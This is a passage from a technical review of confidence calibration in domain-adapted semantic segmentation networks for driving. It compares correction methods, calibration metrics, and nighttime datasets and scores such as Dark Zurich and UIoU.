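To motivate the method, Wang and colleagues measured ECE separately on correctly and incorrectly labelled pixels. The error was much higher on the incorrect pixels, and they concluded that these contribute most to miscalibration. But a perfectly calibrated network would give the same result. Among its pixels with a confidence of 0.8, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2 for the correct ones, whose accuracy is 1, and 0.8 for the incorrect ones, whose accuracy is 0. The comparison therefore does not show that a network is overconfident.

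The classifier also cannot separate right from wrong labels among pixels with the same probabilities. In the earlier example, where 70% of the grey pixels are road and 30% are pavement, it has to treat them all alike. It can learn which patterns of probabilities usually accompany errors in the source images, but these are likely to be patterns in which the network is already unsure.

Results for another method in the same study, a modified form of Meta-Cal, support this reading. The method applies a large temperature wherever a prediction's entropy exceeds a threshold. On SYNTHIA to Cityscapes, it achieved 56% to 82% of selective scaling's reduction in ECE. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from making uncertain predictions even less confident, which suits a network whose accuracy has fallen. Confident mistakes, which are more dangerous to a planner, are the hardest for either method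 to find.

Better error detection would help calibration. When Wang and colleagues varied the share of mistakes that the classifier found, ECE fell steadily as the share rose. They ran this test on ordinary photographs, without a domain shift.

### Averaging several networks

An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. It needs no calibration labels and can lower ECE in two ways. The average is often more accurate than the individual networks, and it is less confident where they disagree. For averaged probabilities, the second effect follows from an inequality:

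$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k p_k^{(m)}$$

Here $p_k^{(m)}$ is the probability that network $m$ of $M$ assigns to class $k$. The ensemble's confidence, on the left, cannot exceed the average confidence of its members. The two are equal only where all members share a most probable class.

This should help under a domain shift if the networks make different mistakes on unfamiliar images. If they have all learned from the same game images to label grey pavement as road, they will agree and their average will remain overconfident. Cygert and colleagues therefore varied the backbone and the augmentation. They did not rely on random starting weights, the usual source of variety, because segmentation networks performed poorly without pretraining. Their ensemble combined three networks trained with colour jitter and two trained with style transfer.

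| Trained on, tested on | ECE, average member (%) | ECE, three networks (%) | ECE, five networks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA5, GTA5 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| GTA5, Cityscapes | 6.08 | 2.45 | 1.10 |
| Cityscapes, Cityscapes | 1.16 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Cityscapes, BDD | 4.56 | 1.99 | 1.09 |

On GTA5 to Cityscapes, the five-network ensemble also had a much lower ECE than its best member's 4.05%. Pixel accuracy rose from an average of 83.7% for the members to 86.3% for the ensemble. If the members were overconfident in every bin, their mean confidence was 89.8%, and the ensemble's was between 85.2% and 87.4%. Higher accuracy and lower confidence therefore both contributed to the lower ECE.

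On GTA5, the ensemble was slightly worse calibrated than its members, with an ECE of 1.02% compared with 0.21%. The members were already almost perfectly calibrated there, so any loss of confidence from averaging, together with the small gain in accuracy, would make the ensemble underconfident. Averaging isn't tuned to lower confidence by a particular amount, but the reduction happened to be about right on both of the shifts that Cygert and colleagues tested.

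Wang and colleagues found that three-network ensembles lowered ECE on SYNTHIA to Cityscapes by only 0.002 or 0.003. They had built the ensembles from smaller networks to match the accuracy of a single full-sized network, which removed one of the two sources of improvement. The networks in their ensembles may also have been more alike than those of Cygert and colleagues.

The method of averaging an ensemble's outputs also affects its calibration. Suppose three networks give road probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.10, and assign the rest to pavement. The average probability is 0.69. Averaging the logits and then applying the softmax gives 0.91, because the two very confident networks have more influence. Kirscher and colleagues compared both methods on the strongly corrupted Cityscapes images. A single network had an ECE of 0.153, compared with 0.124 for five networks with averaged logits and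 0.087 with averaged probabilities. Applying a temperature fitted on source data to the averaged probabilities lowered ECE further, to 0.062.

### The same corrections on adapted networks

Most of these experiments used networks without domain adaptation, but Li and colleagues tested three of the corrections on adapted networks to compare them with DA-Cal. Their ensembles averaged the logits of three networks that differed only in random seed. The table gives class-balanced ECE on the target domain. The ACDC results cover all four of the dataset's weather and light conditions.

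| Source and target | Method | No correction | One temperature | Local scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA5 to Cityscapes | DACS | 0.2289 | 0.1877 | 0.1778 | 0.1703 |
| GTA5 to Cityscapes | DAFormer | 0.1255 | 0.1030 | 0.0964 | 0.0914 |
| GTA5 to Cityscapes | MIC | 0.1042 | 0.0785 | 0.0742 | 0.0654 |
| GTA5 to Cityscapes | DiDA | 0.0907 | 0.0728 | Not tested | 0.0609 |
| SYNTHIA to Cityscapes | DACS | 0.2730 | 0.2388 | 0.2270 | 0.2030 |
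| SYNTHIA to Cityscapes | DAFormer | 0.1868 | 0.1658 | 0.1587 | 0.1449 |
| SYNTHIA to Cityscapes | MIC | 0.1668 | 0.1356 | 0.1298 | 0.1056 |
| SYNTHIA to Cityscapes | DiDA | 0.1548 | 0.1287 | Not tested | 0.0989 |
| Cityscapes to ACDC | DACS | 0.3245 | 0.2807 | 0.2656 | 0.2565 |
| Cityscapes to ACDC | DAFormer | 0.2282 | 0.2015 | 0.1929 | 0.1773 |
| Cityscapes to ACDC | MIC | 0.1886 | 0.1567 | 0.1489 | 0.1456 |
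| Cityscapes to ACDC | DiDA | 0.1761 | 0.1499 | Not tested | 0.1412 |

Every correction lowered ECE in every comparison. A single temperature fitted on source data cut it by 11% to 25%, and an ensemble cut it by 20% to 37%. For MIC on GTA5 to Cityscapes, adaptation had lowered ECE from 0.1806 to 0.1042. The temperature lowered it to 0.0785 without changing any predicted labels, and the ensemble lowered it to 0.0654, close to the uncorrected oracle's 0.0592. Adaptation therefore left some calibration error that a separate correction could remove, which is consistent with the third view.

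If the temperature reduced overconfidence on the target, it must have been above 1, which suggests that the adapted networks were overconfident on source images too. Some overconfidence remained on the target, and Li and colleagues confirm that the best temperatures for source and target differed noticeably. Local scaling improved on the single temperature by only 0.4 to 1.5 points, a smaller advantage than de Jorge and colleagues describe, but it did so in all nine tests, including those with SYNTHIA as the source. Adaptation makes a network treat source and target images more alike, which may help a correction learned on one work on the other.

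Accuracy still mattered after correction. On each of the three shifts, the four adaptation methods kept the same calibration order after temperature scaling, from DACS (worst) to DiDA (best). On GTA5 to Cityscapes, uncorrected DiDA had a lower ECE than DAFormer with either temperature scaling or an ensemble.

Li and colleagues did not correct the source-only networks, so it is unclear from the table how much of adaptation's calibration benefit a simple correction could have achieved alone. They also did not test clustering or selective scaling.

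### Corrections that change the labels

Some of the more flexible corrections also change the segmentation. Matrix scaling replaces a pixel's logits $z$ with $Wz + b$, where $W$ is a matrix and $b$ contains one offset per class. Dirichlet calibration applies the same transformation to the log probabilities. If the fit adds 0.3 to every road logit, a pixel with logits of 2.0 for pavement and 1.8 for road changes from pavement to road.

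Kirscher and colleagues measured how often this happens on clean Cityscapes images. They scored accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true pixels of a class, divided by the sum of the two areas. All results below start from the same ensemble with averaged logits.

| Correction | Relabelled pixels (%) | Dice score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 79.4 | 0.058 |
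| One temperature | 0 | 79.4 | 0.012 |
| Matrix scaling | 3.8 | 73.4 | 0.045 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 2.3 | 70.4 | 0.035 |
| Dirichlet calibration for each predicted class | 5.0 | 74.2 | 0.035 |

Half of the label changes from matrix scaling turned a correct label into a wrong one, while 30% corrected a wrong label. The changes were concentrated along object borders, where two classes have similar logits. The damage grew under strong corruption. With averaged probabilities, the version with a separate calibrator for each predicted class relabelled 11.1% of pixels and cut the Dice score from 68.2 to 57.7.

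These corrections have hundreds or thousands of parameters, fitted to 50 images by minimising NLL. The fit can lower NLL by shifting probability towards classes that are common in those images, even if rarer classes lose pixels. Reporting only ECE or NLL after such a correction can therefore hide a loss of accuracy.

Kirscher and colleagues prove that matrix scaling reduces to ordinary temperature scaling if it must never change the predicted class. To keep more flexibility, they fitted a separate matrix for each predicted class and constrained it to keep that class ranked first. On Cityscapes, the Dice score stayed at 79.4, and NLL was 0.327, slightly lower than the 0.338 with a single temperature. But ECE was 0.038, about three times as high as with a single temperature, so the extra flexibility did not clearly improve calibration.

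### Computation

The corrections differ far more in cost than in the labels they require.

| Correction | What it adds before deployment | What it adds for each image |
|---|---|---|
| One temperature | One fitted number | One division per logit |
| Clustering | 16 fitted temperatures | A search for the nearest cluster |
| Local scaling | A calibration network with about 3,500 parameters for 20 classes | One pass through that network |
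| Selective scaling | A three-layer classifier and a temperature | One classification per pixel |
| Five-network ensemble | Four more trained networks | Four more full predictions |

Fitting a temperature takes little data and little computation. Kirscher and colleagues found that results largely stabilised with 25 or more calibration images. Source images already have labels, so using them for calibration requires no extra labelling. Labelling 50 target images would take 75 hours at the 90 minutes per image that Cityscapes annotators needed.

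Ensembles need more computation to train and to run. Li and colleagues report 16.2 hours to train DAFormer once and 25.4 hours for DACS, so a three-network ensemble takes about 49 hours with DAFormer or 76 with DACS. A car would also have to run all three networks on every frame. One way to avoid the extra training is to train a single network with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of it, and average several predictions with dropout still active. Averaging five predictions lowered MIC's ECE on GTA5 to Cityscapes to 0.0712, between the results for local scaling and the ensemble, but it multiplies the computation for each image by five.

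Cygert and colleagues, who say ensembles require a lot of computation, also used theirs to train a single network. They kept the ensemble's predictions on target images as hard pseudo-labels wherever its confidence was above 0.9, and fine-tuned a ResNet-101 on them. Its mIoU on Cityscapes rose from 40.4 to 44.0, compared with 41.2 when the network learned from its own pseudo-labels. The car then needs to run only one network, but they did not report that network's ECE. Training on hard pseudo-labels pushes confidence towards 1, so the network may have gained some of the ensemble's accuracy without its calibration.

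## Whether a lower calibration error means more than a higher accuracy

Adaptation can lower a network's ECE and also make the network more confident in its errors. Researchers who think adaptation improves calibration point to the first effect, while those who think it harms calibration point to the second.

Suppose a source-only network has 80% confidence on every pixel and is right on 60% of them, so its ECE is 20 points. After adaptation, it has 95% confidence on every pixel and is right on 85% of them, which halves its ECE to 10 points. But before adaptation, the actual error rate was twice the rate implied by the network's confidence (40% against 20%), and afterward it is three times the implied rate (15% against 5%).

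With only two classes, the confidence determines both probabilities, so the NLL follows from the same numbers. Before and after adaptation it is

$$-0.6\ln 0.8 - 0.4\ln 0.2 = 0.78 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -0.85\ln 0.95 - 0.15\ln 0.05 = 0.49$$

The temperature that would make confidence equal accuracy is the log odds of the confidence divided by the log odds of the accuracy:

$$\frac{\ln(0.80/0.20)}{\ln(0.60/0.40)} = 3.42 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\ln(0.95/0.05)}{\ln(0.85/0.15)} = 1.70$$

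| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 20 points | 10 points | Better |
| NLL | 0.78 | 0.49 | Better |
| Brier score | 0.560 | 0.275 | Better |
| Temperature needed | 3.42 | 1.70 | Better |
| Actual errors divided by implied errors | 2 | 3 | Worse |
| NLL of a wrong pixel | 1.61 | 3.00 | Worse |
| Pixels that are wrong with confidence above 90% | 0% | 15% | Worse |

Most of the fall in NLL comes from higher accuracy. At each network's ideal temperature, NLL would be 0.67 before adaptation and 0.42 after, so accuracy accounts for 0.25 of the 0.28 fall. The part of NLL that temperature scaling could remove shrinks only from 0.10 to 0.07.

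The measure that matters depends on how the car uses the model's confidence. A planner that slows the car whenever confidence drops below 90% would have slowed it everywhere before adaptation. Afterwards it would never slow the car, although 15% of the labels are wrong.

### How accuracy limits calibration error

Overconfidence can never add more to ECE than the share of wrong pixels, so a more accurate network has less room for a high ECE. If every bin is overconfident, the ratio of actual to implied errors follows from the error rate $e$ and the ECE:

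$$\frac{\text{actual errors}}{\text{implied errors}} = \frac{e}{e - \mathrm{ECE}}$$

Published results that include pixel accuracy can therefore be rechecked. The table applies the formula to the unadapted networks that Cygert and colleagues trained, assuming every bin was overconfident.

| Trained on, tested on | Augmentation | Wrong pixels (%) | ECE (%) | Actual errors divided by implied errors |
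|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA5, Cityscapes | None | 39.9 | 23.36 | 2.4 |
| GTA5, Cityscapes | Colour jitter | 16.3 | 6.50 | 1.7 |
| GTA5, Cityscapes | Style transfer | 16.1 | 5.06 | 1.5 |
| Cityscapes, BDD | None | 16.1 | 9.55 | 2.5 |
| Cityscapes, BDD | Colour jitter | 10.6 | 5.07 | 1.9 |

The two networks without augmentation had very different ECEs, 23.36% and 9.55%, but both made about two and a half times as many errors as their confidence implied. By this ratio they were equally overconfident, and the difference in ECE reflects how many pixels they got wrong. Augmentation improved both ECE and this ratio, so higher accuracy doesn't fully explain its benefit to calibration.

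*DA-Cal* reports mIoU rather than the share of correct pixels, so the same check is not possible for its adapted networks. Their ECE fell after adaptation in every comparison, but the ratio could have risen or fallen.

A lower ECE does not always come with higher accuracy, however. When Li and colleagues replaced hard pseudo-labels with soft ones, ECE and mIoU both fell. They also show examples, including cars and riders, where confidence became more reliable but segmentation did not improve. One reason they give is that better calibration can lower confidence, so fewer pseudo-labels pass a confidence filter, and the network may learn less from those that remain.

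### Pooled and class-balanced error

A pooled ECE bins pixels of all classes together, while a class-balanced ECE is the average of the per-class ECEs. On street scenes, the two can differ by a factor of ten.

Suppose a network labels 95% of pixels road with a confidence of 98%, and 98% of those labels are right. It labels the other 5% rider with a confidence of 85%, and only 40% of those are right. The gap is zero for road and 45 points for rider, so

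$$\text{pooled: } 0.95 \times 0 + 0.05 \times 45 = 2.25 \qquad \text{class-balanced: } \frac{0 + 45}{2} = 22.5$$

Pooled and class-balanced ECE can also move in opposite directions. Suppose that after adaptation 60% of the rider labels are right, with their confidence unchanged, while the road labels have a confidence of 99% and are right 97% of the time. Overall accuracy stays at about 95%, but pooled ECE rises from 2.25 to 3.15 points and class-balanced ECE falls from 22.5 to 13.5. A researcher would conclude that adaptation had harmed calibration if they used the pooled measure, and that it had improved calibration if they used the class-balanced one.

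The colour-jittered network of Cygert and colleagues had an ECE of 6.5% on Cityscapes, and the DACS network of Li and colleagues had an ECE of 22.89% after adaptation. Both networks used a ResNet-101 backbone, but Cygert and colleagues pooled pixels, whereas Li and colleagues balanced classes. The two figures are therefore not directly comparable, and they don't establish that colour jitter calibrates a network better than adaptation does.

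The appendix to *DA-Cal* defines the class-balanced version of each measure as

$$\mathcal{M}_{\text{class}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\mathcal{M}(c)$$

where $\mathcal{M}(c)$ is the ECE, NLL or Brier score for class $c$, and $C$ is the number of classes. Li and colleagues estimate these values from 10,000 sampled pixels per image. They do not give the number of bins and, as mentioned earlier, do not specify whether they group pixels by true or predicted class.

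The source-only figures for the synthetic-to-real tests range from 0.18 to 0.36, which is too high for a third reading, in which $\mathcal{M}(c)$ compares the probability of class $c$ with its true frequency over all pixels. Under that reading, the error for a class could be no larger than its average predicted probability plus its true share of the pixels. Each of these adds up to 1 over all classes, so the average error over classes could not exceed 2/19 (0.105) with 19 classes or 2/16 (0.125) with 16.

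Grouping pixels by true label rather than predicted label matters most for classes that a network rarely detects, such as trains for DACS. If a network never predicts trains, grouping by predicted label leaves that class empty, and the average must skip it. Grouping by true label gives the class an error equal to the network's confidence on those pixels. At a confidence of 90%, this class would add 4.7 points to a 19-class average.

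Class-balanced ECE is useful for driving because it gives pedestrians and riders as much weight as sky, but a few trains or buses can determine a large part of the result.

### Measurement choices that could change the verdict

The number of bins has little effect on ECE. Splitting a bin can raise ECE by separating gaps between confidence and accuracy that used to cancel, but it cannot lower it. If every bin is overconfident, no gaps cancel, so the number of bins makes no difference. Kirscher and colleagues recomputed ECE with 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins on street scenes, aerial photographs and brain scans. The values barely changed for most methods, and the ranking of the methods was stable.

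The weight of each bin matters more. ECE weights bins by their number of pixels, whereas average calibration error (ACE) gives all non-empty bins the same weight. Kirscher and colleagues used both to judge a single temperature fitted to an ensemble with averaged logits:

| Images | ECE, before | ECE, after | ACE, before | ACE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 0.058 | 0.012 | 0.122 | 0.039 |
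| Brain scans | 0.340 | 0.007 | 0.096 | 0.167 |

On Cityscapes, the correction lowered both ECE and ACE. On brain scans, ECE fell by 98% while ACE rose by 74%. Easy background dominates ECE on these scans, so the correction could lower ECE by improving calibration on the background but not on the tumours. Road and sky are less dominant in a street scene, but they could still hide a smaller effect of the same kind.

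#### Sampled pixels and neighbouring errors

Li and colleagues use 10,000 pixels per image because de Jorge and colleagues found that number sufficient for a pooled ECE. It may be too few for a class-balanced ECE. A class that covers 0.1% of the scene gets about 10 of these pixels in an average image, or 5,000 over the 500 Cityscapes validation images. If those were divided equally among 15 bins, each bin would hold about 330. At a confidence of 80%, even a perfectly calibrated bin of that size would show an average gap of 1.8 percentage points between confidence and accuracy by chance.

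That calculation assumes independent pixels, but neighbouring pixels tend to be wrong together. A network that mistakes a bus for a truck can mislabel thousands of pixels at once. If the correctness of two pixels from the same image has a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ pixels, taken $m$ per image, give about as much information on accuracy as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.05$, five million pixels from 500 images are worth about 10,000. Doubling the number of pixels per image would add almost nothing, because the number of images sets the limit.

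A valid margin of error has to come from resampling whole images. Kirscher and colleagues did this over three random splits of the Cityscapes validation set, with 400 test images in each. A single uncorrected network had an ECE of 0.063, with a 95% interval from 0.059 to 0.067. The ensemble corrected with one temperature had an ECE of 0.012, with an interval from 0.005 to 0.025, so small differences between good corrections can easily be noise.

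The reductions of 6.5 to 9.1 points from adaptation in *DA-Cal* are far larger than the width of either interval. This comparison is only a rough guide, because a class-balanced ECE is likely to vary more and resampling images does not capture the differences between training runs.

#### Object boundaries

Calibration is much worse at the edges of objects. Kirscher and colleagues measured this with a boundary-aware ECE, which divides pixels into four bands by distance from the nearest true boundary (under 3 pixels, 3 to 7, 7 to 15, and over 15) and gives more weight to the closer bands. The single network with an ECE of 0.063 had a boundary-aware ECE of 0.182.

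Boundary-aware ECE can rank corrections differently from ordinary ECE. A single temperature gave the ensemble an ECE of 0.012. A more flexible correction, which has a separate matrix for each predicted class but keeps all classes in their original order, gave 0.035. Both had a boundary-aware ECE of 0.079, so the difference in ECE came mainly from the interiors of objects.

Adaptation could have a similarly uneven effect. If a network stops labelling whole stretches of road as pavement, ECE can fall sharply without any improvement along the kerb, which limits how far a car can steer.

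#### Pixels that the score leaves out

Benchmarks exclude pixels that have no label or belong to a class outside the evaluation list. On IDD, de Jorge and colleagues scored only the 19 Cityscapes classes, which do not include auto-rickshaws. The networks therefore mislabelled every auto-rickshaw, but these errors did not count towards ECE.

Leaving out the pixels for which no available label is right can change the ECE a lot. Suppose an overconfident network has an ECE of 5% on the 90% of pixels that are scored, and a confidence of 80% on the 10% that are left out. Its ECE over the whole image would be 12.5%, because all its predictions on the left-out pixels are wrong.

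De Jorge and colleagues separately tested how well the networks could tell pixels of unknown classes from pixels of familiar ones. The area under the ROC curve was roughly 0.7 to 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The networks were therefore usually less confident on unknown pixels than on familiar ones, but the two ranges of confidence overlapped considerably.

None of the adaptation studies described here reports ECE both with and without ignored pixels, so the effect of those pixels on a before-and-after comparison is unknown. Ignored pixels also make it harder to compare studies. Kirscher and colleagues used 20 classes on Cityscapes instead of the usual 19, and the extra class is probably unlabelled area. The problem is worse at night, because annotators cannot identify some pixels at all.

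### Whether errors get lower confidence

Calibration is different from ranking, which is the ability to give wrong pixels lower confidence than right ones. A network that has 70% confidence on every pixel and is right on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which pixels are wrong. A network that is right on only 60% of pixels, with 99% confidence on those and 95% on the rest, ranks them perfectly but has an ECE of about 37 points.

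A good confidence ranking helps a planner that only needs to know which parts of an image to trust least. It is also what self-training needs to choose pseudo-labels, as long as the method keeps a fixed share of them instead of using a confidence threshold.

*Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, like many other papers, treats temperature scaling as leaving the ranking of pixels by confidence unchanged. This is true only with two classes. With three, a pixel with logits (1.75, 0, 0) has a confidence of 0.74, and one with logits (3, 2, −10) has a confidence of 0.73. At a temperature of 2, their confidences are 0.55 and 0.62, so their order reverses. The effect is probably small in practice, since a single temperature did not significantly improve ranking in the experiments by de Jorge and colleagues.

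#### Ranking in unadapted networks

To measure ranking, de Jorge and colleagues removed pixels in order of increasing confidence and tracked the accuracy of the remainder. The area under this curve favours accurate networks, which start higher, so they rescaled it:

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{confidence}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $A$ is the area when removal is by confidence, at random, or with all the errors first. This prediction rejection ratio (PRR) is 100% for a perfect ranking and 0% for a random one.

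By this measure, the newer networks did worse than the ResNets on Cityscapes but better on ACDC, even though both groups had about the same ECE on ACDC.

Accuracy did not reliably predict how well a network ranked its errors either. Within each family of networks, the more accurate ones tended to rank errors better on Cityscapes, but on ACDC the more accurate ResNets ranked them worse. Mask2Former was clearly the best at ranking on Cityscapes but did much worse than others on ACDC. A developer therefore cannot judge from source images how well a network will rank its errors on the target. None of these networks had undergone domain adaptation, so the results do not show how adaptation affects ranking.

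#### A learned confidence for an adapted network

*Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* presents ConDA, which starts with a segmentation network that ADVENT's adversarial version adapted from GTA5 to Cityscapes. A second, smaller network then learns to predict the probability the segmentation network gives to the true class. This true-class probability separates right from wrong predicted labels better than ordinary confidence does, because a label must be right if the probability is above 1/2 and wrong if it is below $1/C$.

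The true class is known only for GTA5 images, so the second network trains on those. A discriminator also pushes this network's confidence maps for Cityscapes to resemble its maps for GTA5. ConDA then keeps the Cityscapes labels with the highest predicted confidence as pseudo-labels and trains a new segmentation network on them.

More of the pseudo-labels were correct when selected with ConDA than when selected by ordinary confidence, whatever share of labels was kept. The adapted network's features therefore contained information about its errors that its confidence did not reflect.

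| Network | How it selects pseudo-labels | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| ADVENT | No self-training | 45.5 |
| BDL | Confidence | 48.5 |
| ESL | Entropy | 48.6 |
| ConDA, without discriminator or multiple scales | Learned confidence | 47.6 |
| ConDA, without multiple scales | Learned confidence | 49.0 |
| ConDA, complete | Learned confidence | 49.9 |

The simplest version of ConDA did worse than the two methods that use ordinary confidence or entropy, although those methods also differ in other ways. Most of the gain in later versions came from the discriminator, so confidence learned on game images seems to need its own adaptation. Even with learned confidence, the complete version scored 0.0 on trains, the rarest class.

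The experiment tests only ranking, but the learned score might also be better calibrated. Suppose the network in the earlier example gives road a probability of 0.9 on the grey pixels and is right on 70% of them. The second network cannot distinguish the correct pixels from the incorrect ones, so its best prediction is the average, $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$, which is much closer to the accuracy of 0.7 than 0.9 is.

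Two things can make the score less calibrated on the target. The second network learns the average from GTA5, where more of the grey pixels may be road than in the target. The discriminator also makes target confidence resemble source confidence, even where accuracy is lower. If this raised confidence evenly, the score would become overconfident but the ranking would not change.

### What a fair comparison should report

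A comparison of calibration before and after adaptation should use two networks with the same architecture, image size and source augmentation, and report pixel accuracy and mean confidence alongside ECE for both. Readers can then tell whether the network's errors became more or less frequent than its confidence implies.

A comparison of two networks' calibration should also report results on the pixels to which both give the same label. Accuracy is identical on these pixels, so any change in the gap between confidence and accuracy comes from confidence alone. Suppose the two networks in the opening example agree on 65% of pixels and are right on 85% of these. If their confidence on these pixels rises from 80% to 95%, they go from 5 points underconfident to 10 points overconfident. The whole improvement in ECE then comes from the remaining pixels, where accuracy rises from about 14% to 85%.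 Pixels on which the networks agree are easier than average, so this test cannot replace the overall ECE.

Evaluations should report ECE both pooled and by class, along with the number of bins, the rule for grouping pixels and the treatment of ignored pixels. A separate ECE for pixels near object boundaries would show whether calibration also improves there. PRR would show whether errors have become easier to find.

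NLL is most informative when a study reports it twice for each network, once without temperature scaling and once with the best single temperature for the target domain. The difference is the part of the loss that rescaling confidence could remove. Fitting the temperature requires target labels, which is acceptable for evaluation as long as the fitting and test images are separate. All of these figures need uncertainty intervals from resampled images and several training runs.

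## Whether the findings hold at night

Most of the calibration figures so far come from networks trained on game images and run on daytime street scenes. A daytime photograph usually contains enough information for a person to label it, so the network's mistakes come from what it learned. At night, the image can lack that information. An unlit building and the sky above it may both appear as the same black, and adaptation cannot recover the boundary between them from those pixels alone.

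A network can be well calibrated even on the dark, featureless parts of a night image if its confidence is as low as its accuracy. Training on hard pseudo-labels raises confidence, and training on labelled source images limits that rise mainly where the images contain similar-looking pixels. Cityscapes was filmed by day and probably has few featureless black areas, so training on its labels should limit confidence less in those parts of a night image. Adaptation may therefore improve calibration less at night, though this needs testing.

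### Labelling what nobody can recognise

Benchmarks usually ignore areas that annotators could not recognise, but having annotators guess the labels is not a good alternative. Sakaridis and colleagues inspected the 345 labelled night images in BDD and found severe errors in about 70% of them, such as sky labelled as building.

Dark Zurich's annotators used daytime views to label the dark areas of the night images. The dataset uses GPS to pair every twilight and night image with the nearest daytime image from the same lap. The training laps provided 3,041 daytime images as well as the unlabelled twilight and night images. Two other laps provided the 201 annotated night images, 151 for testing and 50 for validation.

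Annotators first saw only the night image and marked the regions they could identify beyond doubt. They put everything else into a mask of "invalid" regions. They then saw the matching daytime image and labelled as much of the night image as they could, including parts of the invalid regions. A black patch could be labelled "building" and still be marked invalid. The two camera positions differed slightly, so annotators kept these labels away from uncertain boundaries. They left anything still unclear unlabelled.

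About a quarter of the labelled pixels, 90.2 million of 366.8 million, are in invalid regions. To check consistency, two different people annotated each of 20 images. They agreed on 93.5% of the labels and 95% of the mask. At least one of two conflicting labels must be wrong, so the average error rate on those images was at least about 3%. A network that was always right and completely certain would therefore appear to have an ECE of about 3%.

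The validation images seem to be much harder than the test images, so scores on the two sets are not comparable. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2019), in *Guided Curriculum Model Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation*, described an earlier version of the dataset that had only the 151 test images, with 21% of labelled pixels invalid. If those labels did not change, 35% of labelled pixels in the 50 validation images are invalid. RefineNet, a convolutional network trained on Cityscapes, has an mIoU of 28.5 on the test images, but *PEPR* (2026) lists it at 15.2 on the validation images.

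ACDC uses almost the same procedure for all four of its conditions. Annotators could also watch the video from before and after each image, and the mask covers every pixel whose label changed after they saw the extra material. Sakaridis and colleagues report that annotating each image took 3.3 hours on average.

### A score that lets the network abstain

Ordinary IoU requires a label for every pixel, even where a person could not give one. In 2019, Sakaridis and colleagues proposed uncertainty-aware IoU (UIoU), which lets the network discard any prediction whose confidence is below a threshold $\theta$. For each class, the score is

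$$\mathrm{UIoU} = \frac{TP + TI}{TP + TI + FP + FN + FI}$$

TP, FP and FN are the usual true positives, false positives and false negatives. TI (true invalid) is the number of the class's pixels that the network discards and annotators could not recognise from the night image. FI (false invalid) is the number of the class's pixels that the network discards but annotators could recognise. If the network discards nothing, UIoU equals IoU.

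Suppose annotators recognised 60 of 100 night-sky pixels. The network labels 60 of the 100 as sky and the other 40 as building. It also labels 10 building pixels as sky. At a threshold of 0.6, it discards 30 of the unrecognisable sky pixels, including 25 it had mislabelled, and 5 of the recognisable ones, including 3 it had mislabelled. It also discards 4 of the 10 building pixels it had labelled sky.

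| Count for the sky class | Nothing discarded | Threshold of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 60 | 53 |
| True invalids | 0 | 30 |
| False positives | 10 | 6 |
| False negatives | 40 | 12 |
| False invalids | 0 | 5 |
| UIoU | 60/110 = 0.55 | 83/106 = 0.78 |

The score rises mainly because 25 wrong labels in the dark region now count as correct abstentions. Discarding a correct label there does not change the score, since a true invalid replaces a true positive. Discarding lowers the score only when it removes a correct label from a recognisable region. Sakaridis and colleagues prove that if every unrecognisable pixel has lower confidence than every recognisable one, there is a threshold at which UIoU exceeds IoU for any class with a mistake in the unrecognisable regions.

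### Adapting to night through twilight

The 2019 paper also introduced guided curriculum model adaptation (GCMA), which adapts a daytime network first to twilight and then to night. The idea is that a network labels moderately dark images more reliably than very dark ones. At each stage, the network trains on real images with pseudo-labels from the previous, lighter stage, and on Cityscapes images that a generative network has made to look darker.

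Before the twilight pseudo-labels are used for the night stage, GCMA corrects them with predictions for the matching daytime images. At each pixel it averages the two sets of class probabilities, $S_{\text{dark}}$ and $S_{\text{day}}$, weighted by their confidences $F_{\text{dark}}$ and $F_{\text{day}}$:

$$\hat{S} = \frac{F_{\text{dark}}\,S_{\text{dark}} + \alpha F_{\text{day}}\,S_{\text{day}}}{F_{\text{dark}} + \alpha F_{\text{day}}}$$

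The factor $\alpha$ is normally 0.6, but drops to 0.3 where the predictions disagree about something that can move, such as a car. With confidences of 0.5 in the twilight image and 0.9 in the daytime one, the daytime prediction gets 52% of the weight. If the twilight confidence were 0.9, the daytime prediction would get only 38%, so overconfidence in the dark weakens the correction.

The 2020 version, map-guided curriculum domain adaptation (MGCDA), uses estimated depth and camera motion to line up the two views more accurately. But for 1,852 of the 2,920 twilight images, it found too few matching points and used the older alignment instead. MGCDA also makes the repainted images differently.

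The table gives mIoU on three sets of night images. DMAda is an earlier method that also used twilight images. The BDD set contains 87 images whose labels had no obvious errors.

| Network | Adaptation | Dark Zurich test | Nighttime Driving | BDD night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv2 | None | 28.8 | 32.6 | 22.9 |
| DeepLabv2 | AdaptSegNet | 30.4 | 34.5 | 22.0 |
| DeepLabv2 | ADVENT | 29.7 | 34.7 | 22.6 |
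| DeepLabv2 | BDL | 30.8 | 34.7 | 22.8 |
| RefineNet | None | 28.5 | 31.5 | 26.6 |
| RefineNet | DMAda | 32.1 | 36.1 | 28.3 |
| RefineNet | GCMA | 42.0 | 45.6 | 33.2 |
| RefineNet | MGCDA | 42.5 | 49.4 | 34.9 |

General-purpose adaptation raised mIoU on Dark Zurich by at most about 2 points, compared with about 14 for the curriculum methods. When Sakaridis and colleagues mixed twilight and night material in a single training stage, mIoU was 34.0, but training in order of increasing darkness raised it to 38.2, even without the daytime correction. Brightening the night images before giving them to the daytime network reduced its mIoU from 28.5 to between 17.9 and 23.0 across three enhancement methods.

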